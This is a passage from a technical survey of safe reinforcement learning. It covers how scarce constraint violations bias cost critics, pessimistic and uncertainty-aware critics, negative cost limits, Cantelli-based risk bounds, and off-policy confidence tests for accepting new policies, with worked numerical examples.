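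The assumptions also exclude the policies of most interest. Theorem 2 requires both policies to have at least an even chance of moving closer to a violation at each step. Theorem 1 requires a finite average N, which rules out any policy that has some chance of never violating the constraint. Neither theorem therefore covers a robot that avoids hazards in 99% of episodes. The paper gives only an informal argument for extending the results to critics that learn from their own predictions and to ordinary cost values.

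Tangri and Calliess state the problem more directly. Suppose a policy violates the constraint in a share p of episodes, and the gradient of p is estimated by Monte Carlo from N episodes. For any policy, the squared ratio of the noise to the gradient is at least (1−p)/(pN). With 10,000 episodes, the noise is at least about 10% of the gradient when p is 1%, and at least about 100% when p is 0.01%.

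The paradox mainly concerns advantage error. In the same example, however, the typical error in the measured violation rate falls from 0.1 to 0.01 percentage points as the policy gets safer. It therefore becomes easier to check that the policy is within a fixed limit but harder to learn which actions cause the remaining violations.

### Collecting violations with a second policy

Feasible dual policy iteration (FDPI), Yang and colleagues' algorithm, trains a second policy to violate the constraint as soon as possible. When the main policy's critic classifies more than 95% of states as safe, the second policy collects half of the new data, and the total amount of data stays the same.

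The program reweights data from the second policy to match the main policy. If the second policy violates the constraint ten times as often, each violation counts about a tenth as much, so the average is unchanged but is estimated from more examples. The weight of a state is the product of the probability ratios of all the actions that led to it, so small differences compound. If each action were 10% less likely under the main policy, the weight after 50 steps would be about 0.005. A limit on the KL divergence between the two policies keeps the weights from shrinking toward zero, though this limit is 5, which is 500 times TRPO's usual limit.

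This method reduces noise without making the estimates pessimistic, and its safety test is deliberately somewhat lenient. The main policy treats an action as safe if its predicted F is at most 0.1, because approximation errors make the predictions positive almost everywhere. An action with a 10% chance of causing a violation at the next step would pass.

The experiments covered 14 Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a cost limit of zero, 2 million steps and five seeds. In the goal task with a point-shaped robot, FDPI averaged 0.09 unsafe steps per episode late in training, while the same algorithm without the second policy averaged 0.61 with almost the same return. In the box-pushing task, the averages were 0.44 and 0.78, but the variation between seeds was too large to establish a difference. Averaged over all tasks, FDPI had the lowest cost of the nine constrained algorithms compared.

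The data also support the proposed mechanism. Without the second policy, violations made up less than 1% of the stored data in nearly all tasks. Adding it raised that share about tenfold in most of them, and in the four tasks where the researchers measured the critic's error, the errors were more tightly concentrated around zero. But more violations did not always help. When the second policy started collecting data at a threshold of 50% instead of 95%, the average cost rose from 0.3% to 2% of unconstrained PPO's, possibly because the data then differed too much from the main policy's.

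FDPI requires many deliberate violations during training. Yang and colleagues intend it for simulators, where only the final policy has to be safe. Even that policy has no safety guarantee, because both theorems concern the error of an estimate and neither limits a trained policy's violations.

### A critic that overestimates the probability of failure

Outside a simulator, a program cannot seek out failures, so it may have to assume that unfamiliar actions are dangerous. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) applies this assumption to tasks in which a failure has a cost of 1 and ends the episode, so the expected total cost is the probability of failure.

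Their critic minimizes

½ · E[(Q_C − target)²] − α · (E_policy[Q_C] − E_data[Q_C]).

The first part is the usual squared error. The second rewards the critic for giving high predictions to actions that the current policy would choose and low predictions to actions in the stored data. If the critic is a table, setting the derivative to zero shows that each prediction moves from its target by

α · (π(a|s)/β(a|s) − 1),

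where β(a|s) is the action's share of the stored data in that state.

Suppose the stored actions at the crossing are 90% braking and 10% driving on. If the policy now drives on 20% of the time, the critic raises the predicted cost of driving on by α and lowers that of braking by 0.11α, which discourages the change. But if the policy becomes safer and drives on only 5% of the time, the critic lowers the predicted cost of driving on by 0.5α. This kind of pessimism therefore discourages any departure from past behavior, even one that makes the policy safer. The predicted cost averaged over the policy's own actions is never too low, but the predictions for individual actions can be.

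The program also uses the critic to screen actions. It draws an action from the policy and carries it out only if the predicted cost is below a threshold. Otherwise it draws again, up to 100 times. If no action passes, it takes the one with the lowest predicted cost. The threshold is (1−γ) times the gap between the permitted failure rate and the failure rate in the previous round. With γ = 0.99, a permitted rate of 10% and a previous rate of 5%, the threshold is 0.0005.

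Theorem 1 of Bharadhwaj and colleagues extends CPO's Proposition 2. With high probability, the new policy's chance of failure is at most

d + ζ − Δ/(1−γ) + √(2δ) · γε_C/(1−γ)²,

where d is the permitted failure rate, ζ is the sampling error in the old policy's failure rate and Δ is the average overestimate of the cost advantages. Unlike CPO's proposition, this bound includes estimation error, and pessimism lowers it. In principle, enough pessimism restores the guarantee in full.

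With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, Δ must be at least 14 times ε_C to cancel the last term. Without Δ, the bound exceeds a probability of 1 and becomes vacuous once ε_C is above about 0.0007. The critic has to overestimate the cost of the actions that the new policy favors by more than it overestimates the cost of other actions, because raising all predictions equally leaves the advantages unchanged. Nobody can verify that it does so without knowing the true advantages.

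The theorem also assumes that each update satisfies the estimated constraint. The implementation takes gradient steps on a Lagrangian objective, so any given update may violate the constraint. In simulated navigation, manipulation and locomotion tasks, the method reduced the rate of catastrophic failures by up to 50% compared with earlier methods, a useful reduction that the bound does not explain.

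### Caution where the critic is uncertain

Pessimism can also make a critic less useful for learning. Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues argue in *Safe But Not Sorry* (2025) that conservative critics predict high costs across large regions without distinguishing dangerous actions from merely unfamiliar ones. The slope of the predicted cost flattens when pessimism raises predictions more in safe regions than in dangerous ones. If the true costs are 1 in a safe region and 5 in a dangerous one, and the critic predicts 4 and 5, the difference that should steer the policy shrinks from 4 to 1.

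The uncertain safety critic (USC) varies the strength of its pessimism. For each recorded action, it calculates an uncertainty score u, which is high when the prediction depends on parameters that the rest of the batch barely determines. It then weights the pessimistic term by log(1+u) and doubles that weight if the predicted cost is above the batch average. A second step moves the predictions for the most uncertain examples toward a weighted average of the costs of similar, better-known examples.

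The printed formula does not match this description. It adds the predicted costs of randomly chosen actions to the loss and subtracts the predicted cost of the recorded action. Minimizing this loss would lower the predictions for unfamiliar actions, whereas Bharadhwaj and colleagues raise them. It is therefore unclear how much of the results comes from the intended mechanism.

In a navigation task with 20 hazards, the researchers compared the critics' cost maps with a true map. The mean squared error in the slope was 0.58 for a plain critic, 1.95 for the conservative critic and 0.10 for USC. The conservative critic had the most accurate contrast between safe and hazardous areas, with an error of 0.04 compared with 0.08 for USC, but its slope was a poor guide to which way to move.

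The next table shows average costs during training, with rewards in parentheses, for two tasks in which a car must press the right button. The cost limit was 5.

| Method | 8 hazards | 14 hazards |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 9.5 (6.2) | 10.3 (7.5) |
| Plain cost critic | 6.0 (5.1) | 4.0 (2.5) |
| Conservative critic | 5.6 (5.5) | 6.5 (6.5) |
| USC | 6.0 (6.4) | 6.3 (7.7) |

USC earned more reward than the other critics at a similar cost to the conservative one. Bethell and colleagues report that it committed about 40% fewer violations than the unconstrained method. USC's average cost exceeded the limit in four of the six tasks, though only slightly in one. In ten test runs per task after training, USC always pressed the right button, while the conservative critic's policy succeeded in 70% and 80% of runs.

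The paper's one theorem gives conditions under which sampling actions uniformly makes the pessimistic term larger than the other sampling method does. It does not bound the cost of any policy. USC improves the balance between reward and cost, but it weakens the conservative critic's systematic overestimate of cost, the only feature of that critic that could support a guarantee.

### Limits below zero

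Lowering the limit also adds pessimism, without changing the critic. In *AutoCost*, He, Zhao and Liu (2023) tried this with CPO and PPO-Lagrangian in Safety Gym. Neither algorithm had reached zero violations with a limit of zero, so the researchers lowered the limit to −0.1 and then to −1.0.

CPO came close to zero violations with a cost limit of −0.1 and reached zero with a limit of −1.0, but lost much of its reward. Costs in these tasks are never negative, so no policy can meet a negative limit. CPO therefore resorts to its recovery steps, which ignore the reward. The −0.1 limit may have been less effective because CPO's linear approximation can predict a slightly negative cost, which makes the limit appear attainable.

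With a negative cost limit, PPO-Lagrangian behaved much as it did with a limit of zero. He et al. explain that a negative limit applies roughly the same penalty at each update. With a limit of zero, the cost weight does not fall, because the cost is never below the limit. A negative limit only makes the weight rise somewhat faster.

The theoretical argument for training against a stricter limit requires that some policy satisfy that limit, and none could in this experiment. CPO's success with a limit of −1.0 therefore came from switching its objective, and its bound for ordinary updates did not apply.

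He and colleagues then left the limit at zero and searched for an extra cost to add. A network with 41 parameters calculated this cost from the robot's hazard sensors. An evolutionary search began with 50 random versions of the network, trained both algorithms with each, and kept the 10% with the fewest violations to build the next generation. The best version assigned a cost to positions next to a hazard, much like the extra cost in MICE.

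With this addition, both algorithms reached zero violations on the training task, on three variants with other goals or obstacles, and with a car-like robot. Rewards were lower than without the extra cost. With a four-legged robot, only PPO-Lagrangian learned a useful policy without violations. A hand-designed cost that tripled the margin around each hazard also eliminated violations but earned much less reward.

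The sum of the real and added costs stayed above the limit of zero throughout training, so both algorithms violated the constraint they were trained on even as the real violations disappeared. The improvement came from an earlier and more frequent warning signal. It was observed over a finite number of episodes, and the search that produced it required training many agents that violated the constraint.

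### Bounding the chance of a high cost

The Cantelli method of Tangri and Calliess, called Canary in the paper, limits the probability that an episode's total cost C exceeds a limit d to at most q. It uses Cantelli's inequality, which for a mean cost μ below d and a standard deviation σ states that

P(C ≥ d) ≤ σ² / (σ² + (d − μ)²).

The right-hand side is at most q when the mean is at least √(1/q − 1) standard deviations below the limit. For q = 2%, this is 7 standard deviations, so with a limit of 150 and a standard deviation of 10, the mean cost must be 80 or less. If costs followed a normal distribution, about 2 standard deviations would be enough.

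This is pessimistic about the shape of the cost distribution. If μ and σ are exact and meet the condition, the chance of exceeding the limit is at most q for every distribution. No bound that uses only the mean and variance can be tighter. But the inequality does not protect against errors in μ and σ.

To predict how an update changes the variance, the program also needs a surrogate for the average squared total cost. It keeps a running total y of the costs from earlier steps and gives a step with cost c an artificial cost of c² + 2yc. For example, costs of 3 and then 2 produce artificial costs of 9 and 16, which add up to 25, the square of the total. CPO's method also works for this artificial cost but needs a second set of advantage estimates.

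Canary partly avoids the shortage of violations by learning from every episode with any cost, because each affects the mean and variance. A method that counts violations learns only from episodes that exceed the limit, and one that constrains the average cost of the worst 2% of episodes learns only from that 2%. With 1,000 episodes, Canary could have 1,000 informative examples instead of about 20. This advantage disappears if most episodes have no cost, as is common when only collisions incur one.

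Using the batch mean and variance in the condition introduces its own bias. The square of a noisy mean is too large on average, so the constraint estimate is too low by σ²/(qN) for N episodes, and the policy looks safer than it is. This bias is small, equivalent to underestimating the variance by a fraction of about 1/N, and unlike a critic's bias, it disappears with more data.

Tangri and Calliess tested Canary with q = 2% and 30 seeds per task. The tasks were a four-legged robot with a limited battery (EcoAnt), navigation among hazards (PointGoal) and a small icy grid (IcyLake). In the table, CPO constrains the share of episodes over the limit, and CVaR-CPO constrains the average cost of the worst 2% of episodes. All figures are averages over the second half of training.

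| Task | Method | Chance of exceeding the limit | Runs averaging at most 2% | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EcoAnt | Canary | 0.2% | 100% | 81 |
| | CPO | 3.0% | 0% | 203 |
| | CVaR-CPO | 3.8% | 0% | 123 |
| PointGoal | Canary | 1.1% | 87% | 4.0 |
| | CPO | 6.0% | 0% | 12.1 |
| | CVaR-CPO | 1.5% | 87% | 6.4 |
| IcyLake | Canary | 1.6% | 87% | 0.67 |
| | CPO | 4.1% | 7% | 0.96 |
| | CVaR-CPO | 2.0% | 53% | 0.93 |

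Canary had the lowest chance of exceeding the limit in every task, but it earned the least reward of these three methods. On PointGoal, CVaR-CPO was safe in the same share of runs as Canary and earned 60% more reward.

In EcoAnt and PointGoal, however, every run ended in violation of the Cantelli condition. The median distance between the mean cost and the limit was 6.1 standard deviations in EcoAnt and 5.0 in PointGoal, short of the required 7. At these distances, even with an exact mean and variance, the inequality would only guarantee that the chance of exceeding the limit is at most 2.6% in EcoAnt and 3.8% in PointGoal. The actual rates were lower because the inequality allows for worse distributions than the ones that occurred. On IcyLake, 22 of 30 runs satisfied the condition.

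Some of this caution was necessary. If costs had been normally distributed, violation rates at the same distances would have been around one in a billion for EcoAnt and one in ten million for PointGoal. The actual rates were about two million and thirty thousand times as high, respectively. A method that assumed normally distributed costs could have accepted far riskier policies.

Canary's training guarantee is weaker than the inequality. Tangri and Calliess state that no update is certain to satisfy the probability limit. Their bound on how far an update can exceed the limit omits estimation error, as CPO's does, and contains a factor of 1/q, so it loosens as the permitted probability q shrinks. The inequality could still certify a finished policy, but only with a separate allowance for sampling error in the policy's measured mean and variance.

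## Off-policy evaluation and confidence bounds as a check on new policies

A program can test each new policy before using it, instead of relying on a theorem about the update. It estimates the new policy's return from data that earlier policies collected, an approach known as off-policy evaluation. It then computes a lower confidence bound, a value that the true return should exceed with, say, 95% probability. The new policy replaces the old one only if this bound reaches a chosen threshold, such as the old policy's return. For a cost limit, the program checks that an upper confidence bound on the expected cost is below the limit.

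The test works the same way regardless of how the program found the candidate policy. A biased critic may lead to worse candidates, but it does not make a given bad candidate more likely to pass unless the test also relies on the critic.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling reweights recorded episodes so that they represent the new policy. The weight of an episode is the product, over its steps, of the ratio of new to old action probabilities:

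w = Π π′(a_t|s_t) / π(a_t|s_t).

The estimated return is the average of w · R over the recorded episodes, where R is the observed return of an episode.

This estimate is unbiased. The probability of an episode is a product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's probabilities for the first state and each next state. The environment's part is the same for both policies and cancels in the ratio, so w is exactly how many times as likely the episode is under the new policy. If P and P′ are the probabilities of an episode under the old and new policies, the average over the old policy's data is

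Σ P · (P′/P) · R = Σ P′ · R,

which is the new policy's expected return. The calculation needs neither a critic nor a model of the environment.

At the crossing from the first section, suppose braking always has a cost of 1 and driving on always has a cost of 5. If a new policy lowers the probability of braking from 0.9 to 0.8, a record of braking has a weight of 0.89 and a record of driving on has a weight of 2. The weighted average cost is 0.9 × 0.89 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 × 5 = 1.8, which is the new policy's true average cost.

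A common variant multiplies each reward only by the ratios up to that step, which keeps the estimate unbiased and makes it less noisy. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (Theocharous, Chandak and colleagues, 2020) uses this variant for most of its applications in online advertising.

The proof requires that the old policy sometimes takes every action the new policy might take. If the old policy always braked, the data would contain no record of driving on, and the estimated cost of the new policy would be 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 instead of 1.8. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) shows that if returns are never negative, missing actions do not invalidate a lower bound on the return, because the missing actions can only lower the estimate. Underestimating a cost, however, makes a policy look safer than it is.

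If the cost cannot exceed 10, the program can fix this by scoring each episode as 1 − cost/10 and estimating the expected score. Braking then scores 0.9, the estimated score of the new policy is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and the implied cost is 2.8. This overestimates the cost, which is safer than underestimating it.

### Sources of bias in other estimators

Importance sampling is often too noisy to be useful, so researchers have developed several alternatives.

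Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of episodes. This reduces noise but pulls the estimate toward the old policy's value. With one episode, the weight cancels and the estimate is the observed cost, so at the crossing it averages 1.4, the old policy's cost. The average rises to 1.54 with two episodes and 1.73 with ten, and approaches the correct 1.8 as the number of episodes grows.

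Hanna, Stone and Niekum (2017), in *Bootstrapping with Models*, point out that this bias toward the old policy's value is harmless when the question is whether the new policy is better than the old one. If the new policy is worse, its estimated value is too high but still tends to stay below the old policy's value. The same reasoning does not apply to a fixed cost limit. If the old policy has a cost of 20, the new one has a cost of 30 and the limit is 25, the bias toward 20 can make the new policy appear to meet the limit.

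Fitted Q-evaluation uses a fitted critic instead of importance weights. It works backward from the end of the episode, training a network at each step to predict the reward plus the next step's prediction averaged over the new policy's actions. Unlike the critics in TRPO and CPO, this critic estimates the new policy's values rather than an earlier policy's. But if the network cannot represent the true values, the estimate stays wrong even with unlimited data. Jiang and Li (2016), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, note that this bias is generally hard to measure from the data.

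A model-based estimate comes from running the new policy in a learned simulator. Hanna and colleagues identify two sources of bias in such estimates. First, where data are missing, the program has to assume what would happen, though its assumptions can be pessimistic. Second, if the true environment is not among the models the program can learn, the estimate converges to the wrong value.

The doubly robust estimator of Jiang and Li combines a critic with importance weights. Let ρ_t be the ratio of new to old probabilities for the action at step t. The estimate from that step onward is

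D_t = V̂(s_t) + ρ_t · (r_t + γD_{t+1} − Q̂(s_t,a_t)),

where V̂ is the average of Q̂ over the new policy's actions. The estimate starts from the critic's prediction and adds a weighted correction for each difference between the prediction and what happened. On average, the two critic terms cancel, whatever the critic's errors.

Suppose the critic estimates the cost of driving on as 1 instead of 5, the error that made both actions look equally safe in the first section. The critic alone would estimate the new policy's cost as 1. With the correction, a record of braking gives an estimate of 1, but a record of driving on gives 1 + 2 × (5 − 1) = 9. The average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.8, the new policy's true cost. The critic's error therefore adds noise to the estimate but doesn't bias it. The standard deviation of one record's estimate is 2.4 with this critic, zero with an exact critic and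 2.7 with importance sampling alone.

The cancellation holds only if the critic and the candidate policy were learned from data not used in the test, and the old policy's action probabilities are known.

| Estimator | Main source of bias | Does the bias disappear with more data? |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | None, if the old policy tries every relevant action | — |
| Weighted importance sampling | Pull toward the old policy's value | Yes |
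| Doubly robust | None from the critic, under the conditions above | — |
| Fitted critic | Values that the network cannot represent, missing data | Not in general |
| Learned model | Dynamics that the model cannot represent, missing data | Not in general |

Unbiased estimates remain noisy even with a perfect critic. Jiang and Li prove a lower bound on the variance of any unbiased estimator in problems where each state is the complete history so far. The doubly robust estimator reaches this bound when its action values are exact. A perfect critic removes the noise from the old policy's choice of actions, but the noise from the environment remains, and the squared importance weights multiply its variance.

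### Choosing a candidate and testing it

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) turns these estimates into a complete procedure. The user chooses a minimum return and an error probability δ, and the procedure returns a policy that falls below that minimum with probability at most δ. If no candidate passes, it returns no new policy.

The program uses a fifth of the episodes to search for one candidate and the rest to test it. If it used the same episodes for both, it would tend to pick candidates that looked good by chance. Even testing two candidates on the same data and accepting either that passed could double the error probability. With separate data, the candidate is fixed before the test begins, so the search does not bias the result.

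The procedure can use any of three confidence bounds. A concentration inequality is valid for any number of episodes and any distribution within a known range, but it is usually very conservative. Student's t-test assumes that the average weighted return is normally distributed, which is approximately true only with enough data. The bootstrap resamples the recorded episodes 2,000 times with replacement and uses the spread of the resulting averages. It assumes that the recorded episodes are representative. Thomas and colleagues call the procedure safe with the concentration inequality and only "semi-safe" with the t-test or the bootstrap.

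One simulation tested three ways of computing 95% lower bounds for a distribution with a long upper tail, like that of weighted returns. The concentration bound was never wrong in 100,000 trials at each sample size. The t-test's error rate was below 5% for small samples and approached 5% as the sample grew, while the bootstrap's was close to 5% at every sample size.

The t-test's bound is conservative here because most small samples contain none of the rare, very large values, so their averages are too low. The same effect would make an upper bound on cost overconfident if the rare, heavily weighted episodes are the ones with accidents, because most small samples would then underestimate the cost. Converting the cost to a score, as in the crossing example, also helps with this. Hanna and colleagues found that rescaling matters for rewards too. Without it, their bootstrap bounds were overconfident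 when returns were negative, because most weights are close to zero and pull the estimate up toward zero.

The error probability δ applies to a single test. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (ICML 2015) stated that the chance of accepting at least one bad policy in k tests was at most 2δ, but its errata (Thomas, 2017) corrected this bound to kδ. With δ = 5%, the bound reaches 100% at 20 tests and no longer guarantees anything.

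### How much data a valid bound needs

Suppose that episodes last 20 steps, returns lie between 0 and 1, and the new policy makes no action more than 1.2 times as likely as before, for example by raising a probability from 0.5 to 0.6. The largest possible weight is then 1.2²⁰, or about 38. Hoeffding's inequality, one of the simplest concentration bounds, states that with a probability of at least 1 − δ,

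true mean ≥ sample average − b · √(ln(1/δ) / 2n),

where b is the largest possible value of a weighted return and n is the number of episodes. For a margin of 0.1 at 95% confidence, b = 38 requires about 220,000 episodes. If the program could run the new policy itself, b would be 1 and 150 episodes would be enough.

The number of episodes required grows exponentially with episode length, reaching about 320 million at 40 steps. It also depends strongly on the size of the policy change. With 20-step episodes, 6,800 would be enough if the new policy raised the probability only from 0.5 to 0.55.

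The test therefore favors small changes, much as a trust region does. *Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement* (Cohen, Yu and Wright, 2018) describes this as an implicit bias toward candidates similar to the policy that collected the data. It proposes collecting data with several different safe policies at once, so that the noise is more even across candidates.

Repeated testing increases the number of episodes needed. A run with 2,400 rounds of updates, like the robot experiments described earlier, would need each test to have an error probability of 0.05/2,400 to keep the total error probability at 5%. Each test would then need about 3.6 times as many episodes. With fresh data for every test, the whole run would take about 1.9 billion episodes.

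Most of the 220,000 episodes are needed only to allow for a weight that almost never occurs. If the old policy chooses the favored action half the time, only one episode in a million has the maximum weight of 38. When the other action's probability falls from 0.5 to 0.4, the average squared weight is just 2.2. A test based on the normal distribution would therefore need at most about 600 episodes, which is why the t-test and the bootstrap are appealing.

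Approximate bounds do not help enough in long episodes. If a policy changes by the usual TRPO limit, a KL divergence of 0.01, in every state, the importance weight of a 1,000-step episode has a standard deviation of about 20,000 around its average of 1. A CPO batch of 50,000 to 100,000 steps contains only 50 to 100 such episodes. Importance sampling over whole episodes therefore cannot check an ordinary trust-region update on these tasks. Weighting each reward only by the ratios up to that step helps with early rewards but not late ones.

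In their paper on evaluation, Thomas and colleagues tighten the bound by capping each weighted return at a value c. This deliberately biases the estimate in the safe direction, because weighted returns are never negative and capping can only lower their average. A lower bound on the capped average is therefore still valid for the true one. They choose c using a twentieth of the data and compute the bound from the rest.

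One test of the capped bound used 100,000 episodes of Mountain Car, each 20 steps long, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. The largest possible weighted return was over a billion, but the largest observed was about 316 and the average was 0.191. Hoeffding's inequality gave a lower bound of about −5.8 million, although returns cannot be negative. An inequality that also uses the sample variance gave about −130,000. The capped bound was 0.154, close enough to the average to be useful.

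Marketing suits these methods better than robotics because each customer makes few visits and a single error does modest harm. Theocharous and colleagues used two bank datasets, with about 20,000 and 250,000 visits in which the bank had shown offers at random. Only about 5% of visits were repeat visits, so most importance weights contained a single ratio.

Even so, the new policy had to keep some randomness, and it showed its preferred offer 90% of the time. With 12 offers, that is 10.8 times as often as random display would show it, so three visits that all showed the preferred offer would have a weight of about 1,260 (10.8³). More randomness makes a policy easier to evaluate but usually lowers its return.

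### The effect of bias on a confidence bound

With many episodes, a typical 95% lower bound is the estimate minus 1.645 standard errors, where the standard error is the typical size of the sampling noise in the average. If the estimate is too high by B on average, the bound holds with a probability of

Φ(1.645 − B / standard error),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A bias of one standard error reduces this from 95% to 74%, and a bias of two standard errors reduces it to 36%.

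More data makes the problem worse. Suppose individual estimates have a standard deviation of 0.5 and a critic adds a fixed bias of 0.05.

| Episodes | Standard error | Bias in standard errors | How often the 95% bound holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 87% |
| 100 | 0.05 | 1 | 74% |
| 400 | 0.025 | 2 | 36% |
| 1,600 | 0.0125 | 4 | 1% |

With 1,600 episodes, a policy whose return was 0.02 below the threshold would pass the test 77% of the time. The program would report a narrow interval around the wrong value. Bootstrapping does not reveal the bias, because every resample goes through the same biased estimator. Underestimating returns is safe, but makes the program reject good policies.

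If the program knew an upper limit on the bias, it could subtract this from the bound and restore the guarantee. Hanna and colleagues derive such a limit for learned models. The bias is at most

2√2 · G · √KL,

where G is the largest possible return and KL is the divergence between the true and modeled distributions of whole episodes under the new policy. With a KL divergence of 0.02, the bias could be up to 40% of the largest possible return. The proof loses a factor of four, because Pinsker's inequality has a smaller constant than the one they use and returns in their setting are never negative. Without this loss, the limit would be 10%. In a task with 100 steps, that would still require an average divergence of only 0.0002 per step. They conclude that their limit is too loose to subtract in practice.

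The doubly robust estimator is another way to use a biased critic. Its expected value is correct whatever the critic predicts, so a concentration bound remains valid and a bad critic only widens the interval. However, the estimator relies on importance weights, which limits it to short episodes or small policy changes.

Bias can also come from the weights themselves. Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues (2020) correct for it with a lower bound based on weighted importance sampling, but their method is limited to one-step bandit problems.

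### Error rates in experiments

In their paper on policy improvement, Thomas and colleagues tested repeated updates in a small grid world, in Mountain Car and in a marketing task based on real data. With a permitted error rate of 5%, fewer than 0.6% of the policies accepted in Mountain Car performed below the required level, and none did in the other two tasks. The marketing task had only 10 runs, while the others had 100 each. The version tested reuses old test data in later tests, so the formal guarantee does not fully apply to it.

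In Mountain Car, a single update with the concentration bound needed about 900 episodes to produce an improvement, or 400 when the program used cross-validation to limit how far the candidate moved from the old policy. The bootstrap could produce improvements with as few as 50 episodes. In the grid world, Kakade and Langford's cautious mixing method needed more episodes to make one change than the whole experiment contained.

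The error rate can also be low because most candidates are good. If only one candidate in ten is below the performance threshold, a test that wrongly accepts 5% of those would err in 0.5% of all tests.

Jiang and Li tested this check in Mountain Car with both good and deliberately bad candidate policies. Their program accepted the candidate with the highest value of the estimate minus C standard errors, if this exceeded the old policy's value. With good candidates, the doubly robust estimator led to much larger improvements than importance sampling, which could not accept policies that differed much from the old one. Both methods did best with C = 0, which removes the safety margin. With bad candidates, which were trained to minimize the return, lowering C made both methods less safe. At 5,000 episodes and the same C, the doubly robust estimator was at least as safe as importance sampling.

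Those experiments measured the average value of the chosen policies, whereas Hanna and colleagues measured how often a confidence bound failed. They compared 95% lower bounds with values from a million runs of the new policy, repeating the test 400 times in Mountain Car and 100 times in CliffWorld, where an agent has to move around cliffs. Error rates were generally near or below 5%, but could be higher when the data contained only two episodes. With 100 repetitions, an observed rate of 5% has a standard error of about 2 percentage points.

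The CliffWorld experiments also included a model that could not represent the true dynamics. Its bound converged to a value that was too low, so it was safe but unnecessarily cautious. The researchers warn that a wrong model could equally make the bound too high. The error rate was low here because of the direction of the bias, which a user would not know in advance.

All these tasks have short episodes (at most about 100 steps in the Mountain Car tests) and mostly simple policies. The results therefore support the methods on small problems but do not establish their error rates for large neural networks in long tasks.

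### Testing policies during training

*Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Daoudi, Formoso and colleagues, 2023) applies such tests throughout training. At each episode, the program uses a new policy only if a pessimistic estimate of the total return of all policies so far, including the new one, is at least 1 − α times the total return a known baseline policy would have earned. Otherwise it uses the baseline.

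Good episodes can offset bad ones, as in the average guarantees for Lagrangian methods. With α = 0.2, a program that had matched the baseline for 100 episodes could then have 25 episodes with a return of zero and still satisfy the condition.

The version with a proof uses truncated importance sampling. It weights each recorded episode relative to the mixture of all policies used so far and caps the weight. Capping introduces a bias whose size depends on how much the policies differ, which the program can bound for some types of policy. The confidence margin covers both the bias and the noise, and both shrink as data accumulate. With high probability, the condition then holds at every episode.

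However, the margins were too large for practical use. On a continuous-action version of Mountain Car, Daoudi and colleagues capped the margin at 20 for a baseline whose return was 17. Without a suitable cap, the program needed more than 5,000 iterations to converge. The cap removes the guarantee, although they observed no violations in this experiment.

For larger problems, fitted critics replace importance sampling. One version bootstraps the data and refits the critic to each sample. Another trains five critics on random subsets and uses a multiple of the standard deviation across critics as the margin, like the cost-critic ensemble of Wu and colleagues. Neither version accounts for an error that all the critics share.

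In experiments with simulated robots, the pessimistic estimates were still too high, so the researchers had to tighten the condition by multiplying α by a factor between 0 and 1. With α = 0.2 and a factor of 0.5, for example, the agent has to reach 90% of the baseline's total instead of 80%. They write that the factor was necessary for fully conservative behavior in these tasks, but even with it, the agent was safe only "most of the time".

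The experiments also used a smaller multiple of the standard deviation for the Hopper than for the Cheetah, because the Hopper needed more exploration. The margin was therefore a tuning parameter and did not correspond to a known error probability. The results are averages over only three runs.

### Confidence bounds inside the update

A confidence bound can also shape the update itself. Queeney, Paschalidis and Cassandras (2021), in *Uncertainty-Aware Policy Optimization*, add a penalty for sampling noise to the improvement bound behind TRPO. If Δ is the change in the policy's parameters and ĝ is the estimated policy gradient, their lower bound on the improvement is

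ĝ·Δ − γε′/(1−γ)² · √(ΔᵀFΔ) − σR_n · √(ΔᵀΣΔ).

The first penalty is the familiar one for using the old policy's states, with F the matrix in the quadratic approximation of the KL divergence. The new penalty is larger in directions where the gradient estimate is noisier. Σ is the covariance matrix of a single gradient sample, σ describes how heavy the tails of the noise are, and

R_n² = (m + 2√(m ln(1/α)) + 2 ln(1/α)) / n

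for m policy parameters, n independent samples and an error probability α. The true gradient lies within the corresponding region around ĝ with a probability of at least 1 − α. Apart from the errors of the linear and quadratic approximations, the bound on the improvement then holds with the same probability.

The region must cover every direction at once because the update's direction depends on the noisy data. With 5,000 parameters, 1,000 independent samples and α = 0.05, R_n is about 2.3, which is 44 times the margin needed for a single direction chosen in advance.

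This theorem covers only sampling noise. It assumes that each sample contains the true advantage, so that the samples average to the true gradient. If the advantages come from a biased critic, the samples average to a different gradient. As n grows, the region shrinks around that gradient and eventually excludes the true one, just as the confidence bound in the table above fails more often with more data. Covering the critic's bias would require an additional penalty, one that does not shrink with n, such as the penalty for advantage error in the per-update bounds.

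The practical algorithm, uncertainty-aware TRPO (UA-TRPO), turns the two penalties into a trust region with the matrix F + cR_n²Σ. Queeney and colleagues set c to 0.0006 so that the average KL divergence between successive policies matched TRPO's. This makes the comparison fair, but the trust region no longer corresponds to a 95% confidence level.

Experiments compared TRPO and UA-TRPO on four simulated robots, with 50 random seeds and only 1,000 steps of data per update, which can be a single episode. Almost 40% of the updates that TRPO first proposed had at least twice the intended KL divergence, and TRPO had to shorten them afterwards. UA-TRPO's proposed updates were close to the intended size. UA-TRPO's average return was significantly higher than TRPO's on Hopper and about the same on the other three robots. Its worst 20% of runs performed similarly to or better than TRPO's throughout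 training.

In another test, the researchers shifted every component of the estimated gradient by one standard error in the direction opposite to the estimate. UA-TRPO's average return was then 98% higher than TRPO's on HalfCheetah and 66% higher on Walker2d. Like a bias, this shift is systematic. But it is largest in the noisiest directions, where UA-TRPO already takes smaller steps, and it would shrink with more data. A critic's bias may be just as large in directions with little noise, where UA-TRPO takes its largest steps.

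## Bounds and biased advantages in language-model training

Language-model training uses the same kind of surrogate as robot training, but the setting changes both the bounds and the advantage estimates. Each token (a word or part of a word) is an action, and the state is the prompt plus all the tokens so far. Choosing a token adds it to the text, so the next state is never random. The training program usually scores only the finished response, for example 1 for a correct answer to a math problem and 0 for a wrong one. Responses can run to thousands of tokens, and there is usually no discounting.

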